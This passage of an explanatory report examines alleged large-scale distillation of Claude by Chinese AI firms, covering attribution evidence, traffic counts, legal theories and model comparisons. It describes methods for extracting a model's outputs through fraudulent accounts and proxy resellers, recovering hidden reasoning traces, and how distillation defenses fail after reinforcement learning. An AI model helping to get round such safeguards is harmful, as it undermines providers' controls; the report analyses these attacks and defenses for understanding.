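| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
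| MiniMax | 13 million | none given | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | none given | – | – |
| Total | over 16 million | about 190 million | | |

Alibaba makes up about four fifths of the September total. DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's, but its count was smaller because it covers two weeks instead of three months.

The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges are not in the June letter's count. If they all took place after June 5, the average from then to the end of July was about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Anthropic does not say whether the campaign sped up after the company found it and wrote to the Senate, or whether the company went back to its records and attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

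Part of the growth may come from people now using programming agents, which send a new request each time they open a file or run a test, so one task can produce dozens of exchanges. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged roughly 850 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. That rate suggests software rather than people typing questions, but the count does not measure how many separate problems Claude worked on.

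### From an account to a company

A company that runs the servers can easily count exchanges, but establishing who sent them is much harder because the distillers use false names and intermediaries. In February Anthropic said it had identified each company with "high confidence", and it listed the kinds of evidence it had used.

An IP address identifies the network connection a request comes from. If dozens of supposedly unrelated accounts share an address with a company's offices or servers, they probably belong to that company. But requests sent through a proxy reseller show only the reseller's address, and resellers have many customers. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with other people's requests. In September it reported that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing all of a pool's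 traffic to one company would therefore overcount that company's requests. Anthropic presumably sorts the requests within each pool, but it does not describe how.

Payment records and timing help link accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical, coordinated patterns of traffic, which suggested to Anthropic that one operator was spreading the work among them. This evidence identifies the operator only if a payment leads back to a real person or business, which frequently doesn't happen because the resellers often pay with stolen or virtual cards.

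Request metadata, the information sent along with the text of a request, seems to have been the most useful evidence for identifying the companies. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic does not say what the metadata contained. A programming tool, for example, may send the path of the user's working folder, which often includes a user name.

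A named employee is much better evidence than a shared address, although employees sometimes use outside tools without their managers' approval. Unapproved use is hard to believe for Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts. It is more plausible for DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges, which a few researchers could have produced with a script, but DeepSeek's later 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks make it much less plausible.

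Anthropic also matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to the company's public product roadmap. In February it reported that MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. A quick switch proves little by itself, since many legitimate customers try a new model on its first day. Anthropic used the timing to confirm an identification it had already made from metadata and infrastructure.

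In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is stronger evidence if they identified the actors independently. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and with the authorities, so a second company could be repeating Anthropic's conclusion, including any mistake in it. Similarly, the September advisory and Anthropic's report both link Z.AI to Claude Opus 4.8, but the agencies may have learned this from Anthropic.

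By contrast, Anthropic did not name StepFun in February or September. The agencies accuse the company of distilling four Claude models, so they must have drawn on something that Anthropic had not published.

Anthropic could let outsiders check more than it does. In the same September report, it describes a network of deceptive dating apps and lists the web domains and a network address that the operators used, which security researchers can look up. Anthropic provides no such list for any of the distillation cases. For instance, it alleges that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company but does not name the company, so journalists cannot search for its owners. Publishing such details could expose individual employees and help distillers avoid detection, but it would also make the accusations much easier to test.

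### From a logged exchange to a trained model

A log entry can show that Claude answered a request, but not that anyone kept the answer, put it into a training set, or made a better model with it. Companies also use a model's answers for many other purposes, including writing their own software and comparing a rival's model with theirs. Anthropic itself reports that Alibaba's staff used Claude to build internal systems and to research new model designs. It presents its figure of 151 million as the scale of "distillation attacks" and does not say whether it excluded such work.

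Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that a company that does this depends on the American model to serve its customers, whereas distillation produces a model that can answer by itself.

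Relaying customers' requests to Claude becomes distillation once the company trains on the answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of Claude's answers and had a system for recovering the reasoning behind them, which Claude normally hides. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who were using other companies' programming tools. Xiaomi allegedly saved its customers' conversations with its own model and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave its customers Claude's answers.

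The evidence in these cases comes partly from the content of the requests. Anthropic says that an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise, who believed Kimi was doing the work, sent internal code and working passwords that reached Claude. It says another forwarded request, from a DeepSeek customer, exposed passwords for a Russian government database. Moonshot and DeepSeek had no obvious reason to invent such material, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, it is good evidence that they forwarded customers' requests to Claude, but weaker evidence that they trained models on Claude's answers.

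The best evidence that companies trained on the answers may come from their employees' use of Claude as an engineering assistant. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. These requests would contain the code, and perhaps the names of the data files and the model, so Anthropic could learn what the answers were for without access to SenseTime's computers. Because SenseTime allegedly bought its transcripts from data vendors, who had taken them from users of other services, Anthropic may learn more in this case from the engineering requests than from counting accounts.

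Something similar may explain how Anthropic can name the models that benefited from Alibaba's campaign, which it says were Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February, so the exchanges Anthropic counted from May to July could not have contributed to them. Alibaba may have collected other Claude answers earlier, or used the later ones in an updated version of Qwen 3.5. Either way, the count of 151 million exchanges does not measure what went into all three models.

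Anthropic's figures for Zhipu are also not quite consistent. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days and says that most of them went to cleaning distilled outputs. But it counted only 770,609 exchanges in those ten days, about a quarter of the total, that passed through a program for tidying up Claude's reasoning before training. Zhipu may have had several cleaning steps, of which Anthropic counted one, but the difference shows how much the figures depend on how Anthropic classifies requests.

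Anthropic's case against MiniMax rests on inference. The alleged shell company sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax wanted to collect the exchanges between the reseller's customers and the American models. That is possible, but a company might also resell Claude in China for profit and hide its involvement because Anthropic forbids such sales.

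Anthropic's report also offers little support for the government's most prominent allegation, that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says that the campaigns it attributed targeted its Opus models, and that the "vast majority" of the requests Moonshot relayed over the ten days went to Opus. Only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. That case appears to be Zhipu's, since Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity and gave up. Anthropic may have left out evidence about Fable and Moonshot, or the agencies may have had another source. But Anthropic owns Fable, and it published a long account of Moonshot's conduct without repeating the allegation.

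### How the accused companies have replied

The Chinese companies have said very little. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not replied to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. Their silence is not an admission, especially since they face possible sanctions and their lawyers would probably advise them to say nothing.

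Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, who called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common technique. Distillation may be common, but that would not show whether Alibaba used false accounts. Tian had previously headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered the July accusation with sarcasm. Xian wrote that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a leading model in a record 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the post, along with complaints from AI experts that officials had offered no justification. The short interval does make it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 around Fable, but officials had not claimed that much. Fable 5 had also been available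 before its June shutdown, and Moonshot could have added Fable's answers late in K3's training.

DeepSeek gave a more substantial answer about R1 during peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. When referees asked about the model's data, DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said it had trained the base version of V3, from which it made R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 could therefore have learned from those models indirectly.

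Mahmood cites a DeepSeek paper for the opposite conclusion, saying that DeepSeek described using "external data" to improve R1. But external data need not come from an American model, and DeepSeek denied to the referees that it had distilled one.

Peer review gives this denial some weight, but referees read the manuscript and the authors' replies and don't inspect the training data. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's examples. He added that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work suggested that DeepSeek's method works without them. The denial also covers only R1 and the original V3, so it could be true even if DeepSeek did everything that Anthropic alleges about 2026.

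### Testing the models themselves

Outsiders can also check a model's output for signs that it was trained on another model's output. The crudest method is to ask the model what it is. Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, because the internet contains a lot of text in which ChatGPT introduces itself, and any model trained on web pages can learn to repeat it.

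Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, made a more systematic attempt. In March 2025 it published a test using three programs it had trained to recognize the styles of Claude, Gemini, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's models. The test counted a match only when all three programs agreed, and it matched 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI's models.

The same test missed a known case of distillation. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the programs failed to agree on 99.3% of the texts, and Copyleaks took this as a sign of independent training. But Microsoft had said that it trained phi-4 largely on synthetic data, with a GPT-4 model as a teacher. A student model can therefore learn a great deal from a teacher without writing like it. It can also pick up another model's style indirectly. If V3's training data included many OpenAI answers from ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek says, R1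 could have inherited some of their style even if DeepSeek never sent OpenAI a request. Style is an even less reliable sign of distillation when the teacher only grades answers, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do.

A more direct test would combine Anthropic's logs with the Chinese companies' published weights. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text that was not in its training data. Anthropic could take thousands of answers it sent to the fraudulent accounts, and thousands of comparable answers it never sent to anyone, and measure the probability a suspect model assigns to each group. A consistent difference would be good evidence that the first group, or text derived from it, was in the training data. The effect is faint for a single answer but easier to detect across thousands. If Anthropic published both sets, leaving out customers'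 private material, anyone could repeat the measurement. Anthropic reported no such test in February or September.

The claim that Moonshot passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's may be the easiest for outsiders to investigate. Moonshot's customers have their own records of their prompts and the answers they received, and researchers could compare those answers with Claude's and Kimi's writing. But they would need to know which ten days to examine, and Anthropic has not published the dates.

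## How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

The agencies' September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The Jamestown Foundation calls it essential to the rise of Chinese AI. Some people who train models see it as one useful ingredient among several.

Jamestown bases its view on Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026, in which researchers try to distill the reasoning of leading models and sometimes work on ways to avoid detection. The papers are good evidence of interest in distillation, but they don't measure how much of a commercial model's ability comes from it.

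*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a more detailed case. It argues that well-funded companies in a highly competitive market would not run such elaborate campaigns unless they were worthwhile. It cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. It adds that China has few counterparts to American firms like Scale AI, which sell training data written by experts, so Chinese developers may depend on American models for that data.

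*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) disputes the last point. China has plenty of experts who could write such data, and Beren suspects that its AI companies prefer to distill because models are much cheaper and less trouble than people. Beren's own company, Zyphra, distills for the same reason. If Beren is right, losing access to American models would raise Chinese companies' costs without stopping them.

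CNAS admits that outsiders cannot measure the effect of distillation directly. They lack the companies' data, and training one model with the distilled answers and another without them would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Where the teacher's answers go

Developers first pretrain a large model to predict trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet, and then apply fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Beren says distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the big gains in ability.

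Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, holds a similar view. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he explains that the student model has to generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning, which takes most of the computing power. Another model's answers cannot replace these attempts. A teacher model can grade them, but Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader during a live training run, because DeepSeek's requests were spread over so many accounts.

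A good start can still make a large difference. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times and learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to 1 in 10, that chance becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The model can then learn from about fifty times as many problems. A fairly small set of distilled answers could therefore lead to large gains in later training, even though the company does that training itself.

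DeepSeek's R1 paper compared training with and without another model's answers. DeepSeek first trained the base version of V3 by reinforcement learning alone, with no example answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. A much smaller Qwen model scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after training on R1's answers. The large model therefore did almost as well without copying another model's answers as the small one did by copying R1's. This is some of the best evidence that a Chinese company could build a strong reasoning model by its own methods, though V3 may already have learned from OpenAI's answers on web pages.

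R1 itself scored 79.8%, so the small student model came close to its teacher but did not overtake it. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues more generally that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company with little computing power catch up, and that the company can overtake its rival only by improving its own algorithms and data faster. Lambert thinks the limit is less strict. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus models then on sale, which Lambert attributes largely to internal distillation from versions of Opus.

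### What Anthropic's experiment measured

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports an experiment on a Claude model that had finished only pretraining. The model solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, after training on full reasoning traces from Opus 4.8. The same pretrained model solved 71.8%, or 43 fewer problems, when trained on summarized traces instead.

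The experiment shows that hiding the full traces makes distillation less effective. It does not show how much a student gains from distillation, because both students learned from Opus 4.8. The student trained only on summaries still solved 359 problems, and an unknown part of that success came from Opus 4.8. Measuring the gain would require a third student, trained from the same starting point without using a stronger model.

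The results may not carry over to a Chinese model either. Anthropic had pretrained the student, probably on much of the same data as the teacher, which may have made the teacher's reasoning easier to learn. A Chinese company would start from a model with different strengths and would probably follow distillation with its own reinforcement learning.

This further training could erase the difference, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that some defenses look effective immediately after distillation but fail once the student model goes through reinforcement learning. They used data that is easy to get from current APIs, and it improved students' reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces.

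OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks. After a light round of reinforcement learning, students that learned from exact traces still outperformed those that learned from summaries. A longer round might have closed the gap, or OpenAI's summaries may have revealed less than the data Javaheri's team used.

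### The value of 23 million exchanges

Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges between Moonshot and Claude from May to July but has not said how long they were, so the amount of data and its price can only be estimated roughly. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests about a thousand tokens per exchange, if they meant it literally. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 for the campaigns that Anthropic described in February. The table uses a price of $25 per million tokens, which jc-aiwiki's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists for that model. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, for example, 23 million exchanges would total 230 billion tokens and cost $5.75 million.

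| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $25 per million | Compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 billion | $0.6 million | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 230 billion | $5.8 million | 1.6% |
| 25,000 | 575 billion | $14.4 million | 3.9% |

The higher costs are probably overestimates. A programming agent resends earlier parts of the conversation with each request, so many of the tokens in a long exchange are repeated input, which Anthropic charges less for than new output. Moonshot may also have paid resellers' prices or flat subscription fees.

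The answers would add little to the volume of text used to pretrain a large model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3, so Moonshot probably pretrained it on more text than DeepSeek used. But the answers would be a very large fine-tuning set. CNAS cites an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's fine-tuning data, and Lambert's team used 20 billion for Olmo 3, an open American model. The lowest figure in the table exceeds both. Lambert thinks a set ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be reasonable, and that this much data from Claude could meaningfully improve a model.

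However, more data does not always help. Lambert writes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make the student worse, so a company has to experiment to find out which outputs are useful.

On Lambert's assumptions, if the exchanges Anthropic reported in February were divided equally among the three companies, each share would be 8 to 21 times as large as R1's fine-tuning data. CNAS overstates the difference when it writes that the exchanges, even divided among the three, exceed that data "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than R1's set. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but that judgment covers only the early campaign, because Anthropic later counted 12.1 million more exchanges by DeepSeek.

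The answers also cost little compared with training a large model. If a training run costs $300 million, the three estimates in the table are between 0.2% and 5% of that. This weakens CNAS's argument that the campaigns must have brought large benefits. A company could reasonably spend $6 million on answers that improve its model only a little, although it would also risk sanctions. But the comparison depends heavily on the model. The middle estimate is slightly more than the published $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run.

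The answers may also be worth more than their price to a company that cannot buy enough chips. Producing 230 billion tokens of good examples takes a lot of computing power, and a company that buys them from Anthropic can use its own chips for reinforcement learning. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, and says that getting around a ban on API access is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

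Some companies probably need distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent start-ups distill because they are short of good data, while AI teams inside large technology groups can use data from the group's other businesses. It was written before Anthropic accused Alibaba, whose count was by far the highest. That count shows that a company with plenty of its own data may still distill on a huge scale, though not that Alibaba depends on distillation as much as Moonshot does.

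### Kimi K3's strengths and weaknesses

If K3 is largely a product of distillation, its abilities should reflect what Moonshot could get from its teacher models. A week after K3's release, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published results from their joint tests of its skill at cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The institutes gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measured how far each model got toward a working attack. In a second test, the models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the institutes' results with more exact percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

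| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the V8 flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and tested K3 on only a few tasks because of how it was hosted. They also switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas the public versions block many such requests.

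The Decoder suggests that those blocks explain K3's weakness. A company that distills Claude gets many answers on programming and general knowledge but very few on advanced hacking, so its model should be strong in the first two areas and weak at hacking. The results fit this explanation, but K3 could also be weak because its developer did little training on cyberattacks. The blocks also seem to be incomplete, since Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

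K3 also falls behind in ordinary programming, where Claude answers freely. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives results for two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. On version 2.1, K3 scored 88.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%. On version 4, K3 scored 21.5% and Fable 55.8%. Blocked answers therefore probably don't fully explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks. K3 may just be worse at hard, unfamiliar tasks.

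K3's results seem to fit Kratsios's earlier warning that distilled models match American ones only on select benchmarks. But xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% and 20.3% on the two versions, almost the same as K3, and the administration has not accused xAI of distillation. CNAS makes a similar point about Chinese models in general. Uneven scores are as consistent with a company spending limited resources on the skills its customers want as they are with distillation.

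If Chinese companies distilled American models, the timing suggests they mostly used older ones. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 or GLM-5.2. Fable 5 launched on June 9, according to jc-aiwiki, only days before its shutdown. OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, but the earliest activity described in its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates from the first week of July, when K3 must have been nearly finished. Data from such campaigns is more likely to benefit Moonshot's next model.

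Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14 months. Distillation would produce some lag, because a company has to wait for the teacher model's release and then needs time to collect its answers and train on them. A shortage of chips would also produce a lag, and so would waiting for American companies' ideas to become public.

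### The delayed models

Since October, the American companies' stronger defenses have provided a rough natural experiment. Anthropic said on October 12 that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent. If Chinese companies depend on distillation, their next models should be weaker as a result.

Two people told Reuters that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. At the time of the report, November 26, Z.AI hoped to finish training the model and release it by the end of the year.

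The same source said a new US rule limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers could delay GLM-5.5 further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect on November 19, so it cannot explain much of the missed November date. The safeguards are part of the reason for the month or two of delay so far, and the model's size may be another. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.AI has been building on.

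A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed that company's work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). This is stronger evidence than CNAS's inference from the size of the campaigns, because it comes from someone who knows how the company's work is going. But the source is anonymous and didn't estimate how much time Moonshot had lost.

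Moonshot's larger worry is computing power. The company rents chips abroad to train its models. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing K3. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power would stretch the usual six months between major releases to twelve or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of early in the year. The sources attribute this possible delay to the loss of chips, not to the safeguards. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips.

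The two shortages may make each other worse, because a company that can no longer buy good examples from an American model has to produce them on its own chips.

A delay of only weeks after such a large cut in Claude's answers suggests that distillation is not the companies' core method. But this evidence is limited, because Moonshot found other models to distill, both companies may have been using answers they had saved earlier, and only six weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement and the Reuters report. The next generation of models will provide better evidence, because the companies will have to train them almost entirely under the new defenses.

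### Progress by other means

Three days before the Reuters report, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, the company made considerable progress through its own engineering while its access to American models was shrinking. However, it built GLM-5.4 on an existing model, and the September advisory alleges that Z.AI had already distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year. Even if the new design is entirely Z.AI's work, the model it was built on may have been trained on the outputs of American models.

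The companies' published research also shows skills that distillation cannot provide. Lambert considers their reinforcement learning systems excellent, despite their shortage of chips. DeepSeek showed another such skill by distilling from its own specialist models. Technical reports are weaker evidence of where training data came from, since a company that had broken a rival's terms would have little reason to mention it.

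Cognition, the American company behind the programming agent Devin, has improved two Chinese models by training them further. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio et al., 2026) describes how it trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, mainly by reinforcement learning. The model's score on FrontierCode, Cognition's own programming test, rose from 30.1% to 42.3%, although Moonshot had already trained it extensively that way. Cognition then did the same with K3, whose score rose from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Fable 5.1's. These gains support Beren's view that reinforcement learning matters more than the examples a model starts from. They do not show how well Cognition would have done with a model that had never learned from Claude. If Moonshot did use Claude's answers to train K2.7 and K3, Cognition's models have benefited from them too.

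## Is distilling a rival's model against the law?

American law has no general rule against training one AI model on another's answers, so officials who call it theft have to apply older laws on contracts, intellectual property or fraud to the alleged conduct. Lee (2026) writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the outcome depends on how the distiller got access to the teacher model, and on the contracts and statutes that govern that access. The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler told the New York Times in June that it was not clear whether the practice was illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

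### Terms of use

To win a contract case, a company must show that the other side agreed to its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. The breach is the easiest to show, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both restrict the training of rival models. OpenAI's forbid using outputs to create "imitation frontier AI models", according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

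Showing who agreed to the terms is harder. A person who opens an account accepts them, and if a DeepSeek researcher did so for work, the terms probably bind DeepSeek. But when a company buys access through a proxy reseller, the reseller accepted the terms, not the company. Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* lists this problem, which lawyers call privity, among the main limits on contract claims. The American company could still sue the buyer for inducing the reseller to break its contract, but it would have to prove that the buyer knew about the terms.

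Some distillers may not be party to any contract. SenseTime allegedly bought its transcripts from data vendors. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, found several datasets with no clear source that contained Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data. Anyone can download such a dataset and train on it without opening an Anthropic account.

The loss is harder still to prove. Contract damages are meant to put the injured company where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If Moonshot had kept such a promise, Anthropic would have sold less access to Claude. Its real loss is the customers that Kimi won because of Claude's answers, and a court would need to know how much those answers improved Kimi to calculate it. A court could also order Moonshot to stop, but it could not recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

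Federal copyright law may override some contract claims too. In 2024 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had scraped its public posts. Alsup objected that X was using its terms to create a private copyright system over other people's writing. AI companies have a better case because they sell their answers through accounts rather than posting them publicly. But they would still be using a contract to control text that copyright may not protect.

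A company that won in California would then have to collect, and the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017. They enforce foreign arbitration awards more readily because China has joined the main international convention on them. They can refuse to enforce either kind of ruling on grounds of public policy, and Beijing has called the accusations groundless. It would be easier to collect from Alibaba than from DeepSeek or Moonshot because Alibaba has business and assets in the United States.

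### Copyright

Copyright would be a more powerful legal tool, because it binds even people who never agreed to a contract. The plaintiff must own a copyright and show that the defendant copied protected material. A distiller who stores millions of answers has certainly copied them, so the dispute would be about whether the plaintiff owns a copyright in those answers.

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally do not involve enough human contribution to give anyone copyright in the output. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the Office rejected the argument that the law should change to counter foreign companies distilling American models. Two months later a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author.

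Even if the answers did qualify for copyright, the AI company might not own them. OpenAI's terms give users whatever rights it has in their outputs. Anthropic's do the same, but only for users who comply with the terms, so a distiller could not rely on them. Chinese courts have been more willing to recognize copyright in AI output. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man owned the copyright in an image he had made with an AI model because he had chosen the prompts and settings. By that reasoning, the distiller would own the answers.

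Human programmers wrote the model's software, but a distiller never sees it. The student model has its own weights, and any resemblance is in how it behaves. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that copyright protects expression, not ideas, systems or methods of operation. Philipp's *From Prompt to Clone* (2026) also concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law.

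Patent law is also a poor fit for distillation. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that distilling a model does not by itself involve using a patented method, and that the leading AI companies have not claimed it does.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law is the most plausible legal basis for officials' claims of "IP theft". Federal law protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that the defendant wrongfully obtained, used or disclosed the secret. The statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, but it expressly allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it.

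Opening accounts under false names is misrepresentation in the ordinary sense, so the Chinese companies' alleged methods may well count as improper. But the plaintiff must also identify a secret that the distiller obtained. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat answers available to thousands of users as confidential.

One theory avoids this problem by treating everything the model has learned as the secret. An analysis quoted on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, defines the secret as "the aggregate of learned representations", which the owner makes available only through controlled access. A buyer who takes apart a finished product is examining something the maker chose to sell, whereas Anthropic chooses not to release Claude's weights. The theory's weakness is that the distiller doesn't get the weights. It gets a sample of the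 model's outputs and trains a different set of weights to produce similar ones.

The best precedent for an AI company is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife ran a database of life insurance prices and let anyone look up a quote online. A competitor hired a hacker, who used software to collect more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that collecting public quotes on that scale could be misappropriation, and in 2024 it upheld a finding that Compulife's competitor had committed it. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, more than three times as many. But Compulife's quotes came from a stored database, so collecting enough of them copied part of it. Claude composes each answer as it goes, so even a very large collection of answers would not amount to a copy of Claude.

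In July Sokhansanj said a trade-secret claim over the reported attacks was very unlikely to succeed. He said the case would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of that. More evidence has emerged since. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI listed extracting reasoning among the Chinese companies' tactics, and Anthropic accused Moonshot of having a system to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. In October, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported that its new defenses had reduced the number of reasoning tokens extracted through its platform by a factor of 10 to 100. This implies that distillers had been getting large numbers of them.

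A claim limited to hidden reasoning would therefore be much stronger. Anthropic hides the traces, which should count as a reasonable step to protect them, and its own experiment suggests that they are valuable. The Chinese company could answer that student models can do just as well without them, as Javaheri's team found. It could also argue that it recovered only Claude's reconstruction of the reasoning.

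The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and a separate, more serious crime to do so to benefit a foreign government. The September advisory alleges only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns, which is far from enough to show that the companies ran them for its benefit.

### Computer fraud

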